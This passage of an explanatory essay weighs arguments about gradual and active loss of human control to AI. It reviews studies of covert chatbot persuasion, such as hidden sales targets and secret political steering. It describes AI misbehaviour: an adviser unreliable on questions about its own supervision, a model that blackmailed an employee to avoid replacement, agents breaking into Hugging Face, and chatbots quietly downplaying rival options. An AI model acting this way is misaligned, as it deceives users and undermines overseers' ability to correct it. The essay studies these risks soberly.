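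Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 files concern the system's own supervision, such as how many of its decisions to check by hand, which records to keep, or whether to let it approve its own updates. On these files it is right only half the time, no better than chance. This could happen without the system intending to manipulate its supervisors. Such questions are rare, so its developers had few examples to train it on, and years may pass before anyone learns that cutting inspections was a mistake.

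The system's overall accuracy can still be exactly 95 per cent if it makes 50 errors on the 100 supervision files and 450 on the other 9,900, where it is right about 95.5 per cent of the time. If the official is still right on 85 per cent of the supervision files, she should overrule the system whenever they disagree about one, because she would be right in 85 per cent of those disagreements. If she always defers, she accepts 50 errors on these files instead of the 15 she would have made herself.

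Those 35 extra errors are about a third of one per cent of her files, so they will hardly change the total. An auditor who drew 200 files at random would expect to find ten errors, one of them about supervision. More than a third of such audits would include no supervision errors.

In principle, the office could keep the 100 supervision files away from the system and let people decide them, which would take almost no time and would raise overall accuracy slightly. But these files are hard to recognise. Whether to replace two inspectors who are about to retire looks like an ordinary staffing question, and if the answer is wrong, fewer people are left to catch the next mistake.

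### How the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures spread through society, so the part that is supposed to correct another is already changing. For example, if companies no longer need workers, voters can elect a government that taxes the companies and shares out the money, but on this argument the same pressures would already be changing the government.

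Companies that profit from replacing people have reason to spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. As wages shrink, the state collects more of its revenue from AI profits and has less reason to care whether citizens are represented. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what citizens read and how they behave, making it harder for them to organise.

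Until now, a movement that persuaded its members to stop working or raising children would usually have become poor and died out. If machines did the work, such a movement could escape this safeguard and prosper. The researcher Tom Davidson is generally sceptical of the wider argument, but he calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Ideas that favour handing everything to AI could spread in the same way, changing what people buy and how they vote.

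Duvenaud expects politicians to become what he calls passthroughs for AI advice. He thinks this would work well at first, because politicians with good machine advisers would represent their voters better. But when voters wanted to slow things down, candidates would promise to keep humans in the loop and then find, once in office, that competition with other countries left them no effective way to do it. Every party would face the same constraint, so this could happen without any particular party seizing power. He also told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a state that tolerated protest as much as states do now would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict protest, and they would no longer need people to move about freely to get to work.

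*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes the political end state that their proponents predict as an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but offers no means of democratic participation.

The same links could work in people's favour. A government that answers to voters can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, and people with an income remain customers whose tastes matter. The loops amplify a push in either direction, so the argument depends on the direction of the first push. Kulveit and colleagues think it will come from the loss of paid work, because that weakens people as workers, taxpayers and strikers all at once. If governments secured incomes and political rights before that happened, the loops might well preserve them.

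### Why the authors think people could not reverse it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence over the decisions that matter and there is no realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone does not meet this standard. Nobody could switch off a country's electricity grid for a month, but a parliament can still change who runs the grid, what it charges and which power stations it uses. Kaczynski overlooks this distinction when he moves from "we can't turn it off" to "it is in control".

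Kulveit and colleagues think people would also lose the power to redirect the systems, mainly because they would lose their leverage. A general strike achieves nothing when nobody's work is necessary. Revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, and automated forces might not refuse. People would have to regain their position without most of the methods that have worked for ordinary people before.

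Christiano gave a starker version on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people delegate work to something like 100 billion artificial employees and end up with no other way to get it done. The loss of control would begin passively but become active, because the employees could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement.

The change would also be global. A country with failing institutions can usually copy a neighbour that does better, or at least its most discontented citizens can move there. If every competitive country had made the same change, there would be no such neighbour.

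Eventually, people might even lack the land, energy and food they need to live. Duvenaud thinks the first years could be luxurious, with cheap goods and services for nearly everyone. But after the machine economy had doubled many times, land or energy would become scarce again, and it might seem indecent to reserve an acre for one family when the same acre could run millions of artificial minds. His personal estimate is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on living off a small share of an enormous economy. People who accept the forecast disagree about the moral question of whether a peaceful decline in human power would be bad.

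### Three objections

Kulveit and colleagues raise the most familiar objection to their own argument, which is that new technology has usually made people better off and AI should be no different. When machines took over weaving, threshing and bookkeeping, people moved to other jobs and ended up richer. The reply is that they could move because there was always something the machines couldn't do. Horses show what can happen when machines take over the remaining work too. Railways increased the demand for horses, because goods had to be hauled to and from the station, but motor vehicles later took over that work and most of the horses disappeared within a few decades.

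Some economists would point to comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer that is worse than others at everything can earn a living by doing what it is least bad at. Duvenaud accepts that there may always be some jobs for people, but he doubts they would matter much, because slow and unreliable humans would be costly to involve in production that runs at machine speed.

Unlike horses, people own shares and vote. Davidson's criticism centres on ownership. If wages vanish, he argues, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest it for them, and if AI systems ever earned wages, governments could tax those. Competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own anything, since an investor can compete by telling her AI to make as much money as possible for her. Davidson grants that a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but he can't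 see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose theirs unless the AI worked against them.

Defenders of the argument distinguish holding power from exercising it, much as Aghion and Tirole do. Property rights last only while a state enforces them, and an owner who understands nothing about her companies depends on advisers to tell her what they are doing. Duvenaud's examples are kings and aristocrats. The British tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent.

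The English monarchy is a poor example of a quiet transfer of power. Parliament had Charles I beheaded in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688 after an invading army landed. Later monarchs gave up power in a country where people remembered both events. The aristocracy is a better example. During the Industrial Revolution, English landowners had land, connections and a clear view of what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Those people wanted it for themselves, so Davidson can fairly ask who would play their part if AI systems want nothing of their own. The best answer is probably institutions, because a company or a ministry can keep pursuing growth or security long after doing so has stopped serving anyone in charge. Executives and prime ministers already complain that they have little room to do anything else.

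Davidson's other main point is that AI could warn people. If developers make systems truthful and loyal to their users, every leader will have a brilliant AI adviser that can tell her that her present course ends in her own disempowerment. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to change course. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate and check that everyone kept their word. The loss of control would also be slow enough for people to study it as it happened. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

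A warning helps only if people can act on it, and leaders have gone into wars that their advisers predicted. Suppose one government orders its AI to make the country as strong as possible, and another gives the same order but adds that humans must stay in charge. If the difference in strength is large and only the stronger country survives, good advice won't save the cautious government. If both can survive, as the careful insurer does with 37 per cent of the business, Davidson's optimism looks much more reasonable.

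It also matters whom the adviser serves. A system that serves a ministry may give the minister sound advice about running it but none about whether the minister is still needed. Davidson himself describes a world in which companies offer truthful AI, but most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they treat people who cite the truthful ones as snobs or enemies. Like the system in the licensing office, the systems they prefer could be accurate about everything users can check and unreliable about where events were heading.

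Christiano expected that even informed people would be unsure whether anything was wrong, because for a while most of them would be getting richer. He doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and without one it is hard to say when the few dozen leaders would meet.

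## The case that the danger is overstated

Many sceptics think the danger is overstated, though they disagree on why. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doubts that machines far smarter than people are coming. He writes that nobody knows how to build one, and that futurists have been telling stories about AI programming its own successors since the 1960s. Even if he is right, passive loss of control would still be possible, because it requires only systems good enough for people to hand them work. Other sceptics accept that AI will keep improving but dispute what follows from that.

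### Intelligence is not power

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that control depends on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI and people who use AI. On this view, Hinton's playground analogy is incomplete because people could use AI to help them, as the children could hire other adults.

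Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain from capability to power to loss of control. They want to keep capability from leading to power by limiting what a capable system can reach. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect that to fail, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals.

They admit that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like chess. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do. No forecaster can know the result of an election that voters haven't yet decided, and trained forecasters may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict. They expect persuasion to have a similar limit, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. In one evaluation that they criticise, the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity,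 which people often do anyway, while a gatekeeper who releases a dangerous system has much more to lose.

An experiment from June 2026 is some evidence against the prediction. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in nearly 20,000 text conversations, AI systems moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting donations for Save the Children. But the donations were fractions of a pound, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), so giving them didn't harm the donors' own interests much.

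Tadepalli finds hardly any effect outside the laboratory. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections had chatbots text voters, and 1.7 per cent of the voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. So out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 replied and at most 340 had a long exchange. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats. This is weaker evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and an advertisement isn't a conversation. The low response rate is more convincing, because a chatbot can't persuade people who ignore its messages.

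Hinton's supporters can use the same observation. Tadepalli explains the gap by saying that people are easy to persuade in experiments, because they have agreed to take part, they read long messages, and they trust the source by default. The official with her files is in much the same position. Reading the system's summary is her job, so she can't ignore it as a voter ignores a text message. The election results are therefore better evidence about systems that have to find an audience than about systems that are given one. Linch adds in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that a system would be superhuman at persuasion if it were substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. Its arguments would not have to be irresistible.

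Companies could test the prediction fairly cheaply. Some already pay specialists to phone their employees and try to talk them into revealing passwords. If an AI system made the same calls to equally well-trained staff and got far more passwords than the best specialists, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about persuasion. If much more capable models still got no more passwords than the specialists, Hinton's first premise would look doubtful.

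### When people grant the access themselves

The argument about power is less effective against passive loss of control, because people give the systems access voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this. They think that requiring a person to approve every action usually leads the person to approve without checking, or else lets a less careful competitor win. They prefer audits, automatic cut-offs, permissions limited to what a task needs, and actions that people can reverse. They expect controlling AI in ways like these to become a growing share of human work.

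They also expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead of more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence and then headed for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the counterexample of social media companies, which have arguably neglected safety for years without the market punishing them, partly because it is so hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Bad advice to a ministry about how many inspectors to keep looks more like this case than like a car crash, which happens at a known time and place and leaves a wreck. The same problem affects their claim that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Such trials would probably catch a robot that broke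 traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly, but they would not catch the licensing system that was right 95 per cent of the time and no better than chance on questions about its own supervision.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, answer the argument from competition more directly. They reject the idea that AI by its nature leads to replacing people, and say that developers could put more effort into systems that make workers better at their jobs. They blame the current emphasis on automation partly on the culture of computer science and partly on economic incentives. A different culture might help, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about the incentives, which would also have to change.

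In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of AI weakens the critical abilities that overseers need, and that developers give overseers hardly any tools for the job. If so, people would get worse at the new work of controlling AI that Narayanan and Kapoor predict they will do.

The sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their view after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in the summer of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they concede that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are developing and testing a system. But they maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and point out that people discovered such behaviour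 while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

That early discovery is evidence for the sceptics about active loss of control, but not about the passive kind, in which an AI has nothing to break into or conceal. But if AI's influence depends on access that people can refuse, safety depends on their refusing it, and a leading AI company with every reason to be careful had not restricted its own agents properly.

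In a September 2026 post, Narayanan said his own account could fail if AI systems improved themselves in a fully closed loop. He calls the human bottleneck in AI development "essential for remaining in control". A laboratory that ran such a loop would no longer meet the conditions under which he expects people to stay in charge. A less dramatic warning sign would be an organisation that kept up its audits but had fewer points each year at which anyone could intervene.

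### Systems without aims of their own

A system with plenty of access might have no interest in using it. Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) go further in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, arguing that the idea of a rogue AI is self-contradictory. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford.

According to Archer and Suhendra, people fear a machine that pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it will lie, blackmail people and seize resources to fulfil it. A chess engine is single-minded in roughly this way, but only within the game. To achieve its goal in the real world, a system would need general intelligence, which they think includes the ability to step back when things go wrong and ask whether the plan still makes sense. The rogue machine would therefore have to be intelligent enough to overpower everyone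 yet unable to see that its instructions had become absurd.

Some sceptics call today's language models "plot extenders" because a model continues a story that its context has already started, but can't find the story absurd or take responsibility for it. They see this limit in the model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced, and in the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026) also emphasises that the break-in happened during a test made up of 898 hacking puzzles.

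The supposed contradiction depends on what general intelligence includes. Someone can understand that a target has become absurd and still pursue it. In 2014, investigators found that staff at American veterans' hospitals had been hiding long waits for appointments, in part because their managers judged them on waiting times. The staff had general intelligence and could have reflected on what they were doing. Archer and Suhendra accept that humans also carry out other people's plans without reflection. If so, a capable agent can evidently act without reflection too, at least for long enough to cause harm.

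It is also unclear why the harm should depend on whether the aims belong to the model or to a character it is writing. If a model is continuing a story about an assistant that is about to lose its job, and it has access to a real mailbox, any blackmail it sends will reach a real person. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did in the summer's incidents. That lack of authorisation matters more to the people whose computers were attacked than whether the agents had aims in a philosopher's sense.

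The distinction matters for prevention. If the harmful behaviour comes from the plot, developers can reduce it by setting better tasks and changing the context, but a new context won't remove an aim of its own that a system carries from task to task. Researchers could therefore look for an aim that persists when the story changes. If a model worked towards the same hidden goal while translating recipes, repairing software and drafting letters, and nothing in its instructions suggested that goal, this would be strong evidence against Archer and Suhendra's argument.

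Archer and Suhendra's claim that models cannot question a plan is harder to test. Chatbots quite often respond to a strange request by asking what the user really wants, which looks like questioning the plan. They could reply that the model is only extending a plot in which assistants ask sensible questions. But if every response counts as extending a plot, no behaviour could show that the claim is wrong.

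Even if their argument is right, it only rules out Hinton's second premise, that systems come to seek control. Some steering would still happen without that motive. The adviser in the licensing office got extra applications approved because its developers had scored it on approvals.

The argument gives no reason to worry less about passive loss of control, and if it is correct, that problem is worse. An organisation that relies on systems unable to notice when a plan has stopped making sense badly needs people who can. Delegation gradually removes those people, or leaves them knowing too little about the work to see the problem.

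### Who gains from the alarm

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Philip Ball is dismayed that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. He thinks AI companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else and whose genius is proved by the danger of their product. He thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he doesn't accuse them of simply lying.

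O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the language of rogue minds misdirects public concern. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments would concentrate power if they tried to contain a superintelligence by keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, concentrated power, inequality and surveillance will matter much more than a machine takeover.

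The government's defence of the cancelled humanities grants is a good example of what worries these critics, because blaming ChatGPT was a way for the officials who used it to avoid responsibility.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton personally on a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026, saying "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Huang also called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that a few years ago people had dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

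Huang's "all" is too strong, but Hinton has made at least one famous mistake. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. His mistake supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than it supports Huang, because AI did spread through radiology, but Hinton was wrong to expect that hospitals would need fewer people as a result.

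Huang has a point about the number. Bus companies can estimate risk from accident records, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. Hinton told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment, in which a very capable system acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, and that research could help to find out. Calling for research is a better response than "enough predictions", which comes close to treating a risk that nobody can measure as a small one.

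One reply to Ball is that a warning can be both self-serving and true. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) suggests that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. Many of the people who worry also have no AI product to sell. In October 2026 Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. If Ball replied that they have absorbed the industry's story, he would still have to show what is wrong with their reasons. If financial interest discredits a speaker, it also discredits Huang, because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies.

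Companies' actions will be better evidence of their motives than their statements. That September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed, as did Elon Musk, but agreeing required no sacrifice. Ball's charge will be much less plausible if they accept binding limits that reduce their income and don't shut out smaller rivals, and more plausible if they support only rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

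Neither outcome would show whether AI can steer people or whether competition will displace them, because the charge is about who is speaking. The charge does help us decide what counts as losing control to AI. Suppose one company supplies the same AI adviser to 20 ministries and trains it to favor the company's own contracts. The officials would lose control of those decisions much as they would if the bias had arisen by accident, but the control would go to the company's managers, whom a court could question.

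## Whether AI can change people's choices without their noticing

If a company did train its adviser to favour its own contracts, someone in one of those 20 ministries would have to notice before a court could question anyone. In 2026, several research teams tested whether people notice this kind of steering, and two of their results seem to contradict each other. In an experimental bookshop, a chatbot with a hidden sales target got nearly three times as many people to choose the promoted books as a search page did. In a political experiment, a chatbot argued against its users' beliefs for eight weeks and hardly changed their views.

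### A bookshop with a hidden sales target

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. One group of about 400 used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Four other groups of the same size talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and had different instructions for each group.

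| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People using the search page chose sponsored books at close to the 20 per cent rate expected by chance, so the page had almost no effect. Replacing it with a chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first raised the rate little. The rate rose sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, and all five models did this about equally well.

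To measure detection, the researchers asked people afterwards whether the system had seemed biased, and asked those who said yes which books they thought it had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. Only 14.6 per cent of people who used the chatbot that hid its intent reported any bias, but those who did were right about the books 68 per cent of the time.

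Hiding its intent lowered the chatbot's success rate by 20 points, but it still did 14 points better than the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Comparing these two chatbots is fairest because they looked the same to the user.

The chatbot seldom lied. When it was persuading openly, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival, and it attached far more caveats and warnings to the rivals. The more it played down the rivals in a conversation, the more likely the person was to choose a sponsored book. Praise for the sponsored books was not linked to people's choices in this way, perhaps because the chatbot praised nearly all of them. The chatbot chose its own tactics, so these are only correlations, but they fit the example of the licensing adviser that steers an official without saying anything false. So few people may have noticed because a shopper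 who reads a dull description of a good book can't tell that the chatbot could have written a livelier one.

### Labels, warnings and the truth afterwards

Disclosure, the obvious remedy, did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence. In the group with labels, the researchers warned everyone beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain books, and put a "Sponsored" tag next to each of them. Even so, 55.5 per cent chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2 per cent without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The researchers had chosen the size of their groups to detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may well help a little, but these results give no reason to think they help much.

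Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot was telling them. A label identifies the sponsored product, but the shopper still has to work out which sentences of the advice are meant to sell it. The chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Knowing that the adviser is a machine may not help either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in Tomaino's pilot studies thought an AI had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to convince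 it. People might argue harder over something that matters more to them than when others exercise. But an official who doesn't bother to object to an AI's advice because "it's only the system" could be swayed in the same way.

At the end of the bookshop experiment, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books they had sponsored, and offered the choice again. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the warning and the labels, which supports the idea that they had not really taken these in.

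Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because most stood by their choice. That may be right, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other, and people lost little by taking it. A real seller would promote the books that had the highest profit margin or had sat longest in the warehouse, and customers who learned of that might be less willing to stand by their choice.

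### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers built their own assistant, with web search and an app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, people used it as an ordinary assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's earlier opinion on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The second group kept the unmodified assistant. At the end, some of the second group had one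 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The hidden arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and researchers use it as a unit to compare questions with different scales. If 100 people whose views follow the usual bell curve lined up from the strongest opponent of a basic income to its strongest supporter, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move someone in the middle forward by about one place. A shift of 0.36 would move her forward by 14. Velez and colleagues also estimated that the hidden arguments would change the result of a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and that the open conversation would change it by 21.

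The main obstacle was how rarely the subject came up. The researchers had chosen a basic income because it connects to jobs, money and the effects of AI, but economic problems made up only 1.8 per cent of conversations, and everyday money and work another 4.5 per cent. After five weeks, two thirds of the treated group had not encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy to the home page for both treated and untreated users. Even so, 40 per cent of the treated group, who were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, never encountered the argument.

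The effect was small even among people who did meet the argument, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't explain everything. One likely reason is that the assistant mentioned the subject only in passing. The sentences that named a basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have worn off before the final survey, since it was about twice as large, at 0.14, among people who had an opening for the argument in the day before the survey. Velez and colleagues warn against reading that comparison as causal, because users determined when an opening arose.

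A smaller test on the same platform is more informative. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which the researchers had instructed either to give a balanced account or to present social media favourably. The favourable version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden argument, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. The assistant and users were the same and the slant was undisclosed, but this time everyone encountered it.

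Treated users did sense a difference. They rated the assistant slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. But treated users trusted the assistant as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages. A difference of 0.13 points also doesn't show that any of them could have identified the assistant's aim.

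### Which experiment an official's adviser resembles

The two results are compatible because the systems tried to influence people in different situations. Everyone in the bookshop had come for a recommendation, so the chatbot could try to influence their choice from its first reply. The political assistant had to wait for a chance to raise its subject, and did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The shoppers mostly had no opinion about the books on offer, whereas the voters had already given their opinion on a basic income, and the assistant argued against that opinion. The shoppers also chose within minutes, while their impressions were fresh.

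An AI adviser to a ministry or a firm is usually in a similar position to the bookshop chatbot. The official has to read its summary, has no strong feelings about most of the applicants, and often decides the same day. The political experiment is a better guide to the general public, and to a minister who has argued for the same tax policy for 20 years and uses the system mainly to draft speeches. It therefore supports the sceptics' observation that chatbots have shown little sign of swaying elections.

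Unlike the shoppers, the official has some protection because her office makes the same kind of decision many times and can count the results. Suppose a ministry awards 100 contracts on its adviser's recommendation, a fifth of the bidders are companies the adviser secretly favours, and the bookshop's rates carry over. If the adviser only listed those companies first, they would win about 27 contracts, give or take four or five by chance. If it quietly promoted them, they would win about 41. An auditor would easily spot the difference if she knew which companies to count, but otherwise she would see 100 awards, each with a reasonable explanation.

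Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic about audits, because a chatbot can only influence people through what it writes. Outsiders could send a public chatbot the same questions every month and look for changes in its answers. This is sensible for public products, but outsiders can't query a ministry's internal adviser. Playing down the rivals, the tactic that best predicted success in the bookshop, is also hard to see in a single answer. Salvi and colleagues would prefer structural rules, such as keeping the system that recommends separate from the commercial goal and letting independent auditors read its instructions. Reading the instructions would have exposed the bookshop chatbot, but it would not expose a slant that came from training, as with the adviser whose developers scored it on approvals.

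### How much manipulation it takes

An auditor might also look for signs of manipulation in the text, such as appeals to fear or guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signs predict how much a system changes people's minds. The Google DeepMind study used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements.

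A third of the participants then read cards that argued for one side, without any AI. The rest talked to the model, whose hidden goal was to win them over to one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Akbulut and colleagues published counts of how many people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the model or the cards argued for.

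| Share who changed sides | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, the researchers also counted manipulative techniques. They found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. The model manipulated more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who changed sides was only 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who measured how often a model manipulates would learn little about how well it changes minds.

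Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations that used them were less likely to change people's minds. Conversations that blamed a group of outsiders, or cast doubt on the news media and other sources, were more likely to. Health was the only domain where the instruction to manipulate clearly made people more likely to change sides. Akbulut and colleagues didn't count techniques there, so it is unclear whether manipulation was the reason. They also used another AI model to do the counting. It agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear cases, but on deliberately difficult ones it matched ordinary human raters only 57 per cent of the time.

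The model used these techniques in 8.8 per cent of its replies although nobody had asked for them, so a company could set its system an innocent-looking target and get some manipulation as a by-product. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which conversational agents with hidden objectives but no instructions about tactics steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

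If manipulation means hidden influence, the bookshop chatbot was manipulating its customers even when everything it said about the books was true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. That test is hard to apply to the bookshop, because shoppers could inspect what the chatbot wrote about a book but not what it left out about the others. For an official who wants to stay in control of her decisions, the hidden objective is a bigger worry than orders to manipulate, since a model without such orders did nearly as well on policy and finance.

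### AI against champion debaters

The experiments so far compare AI with search pages, cards and other chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compares it with skilled people. This is the study that Tadepalli contrasted with the lack of visible persuasion in the midterm elections. It collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

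To make the human side as strong as they could, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 4.7 for ordinary people.

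Then 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and to see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they were still about 4 points behind. The AI normally sent 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's message length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

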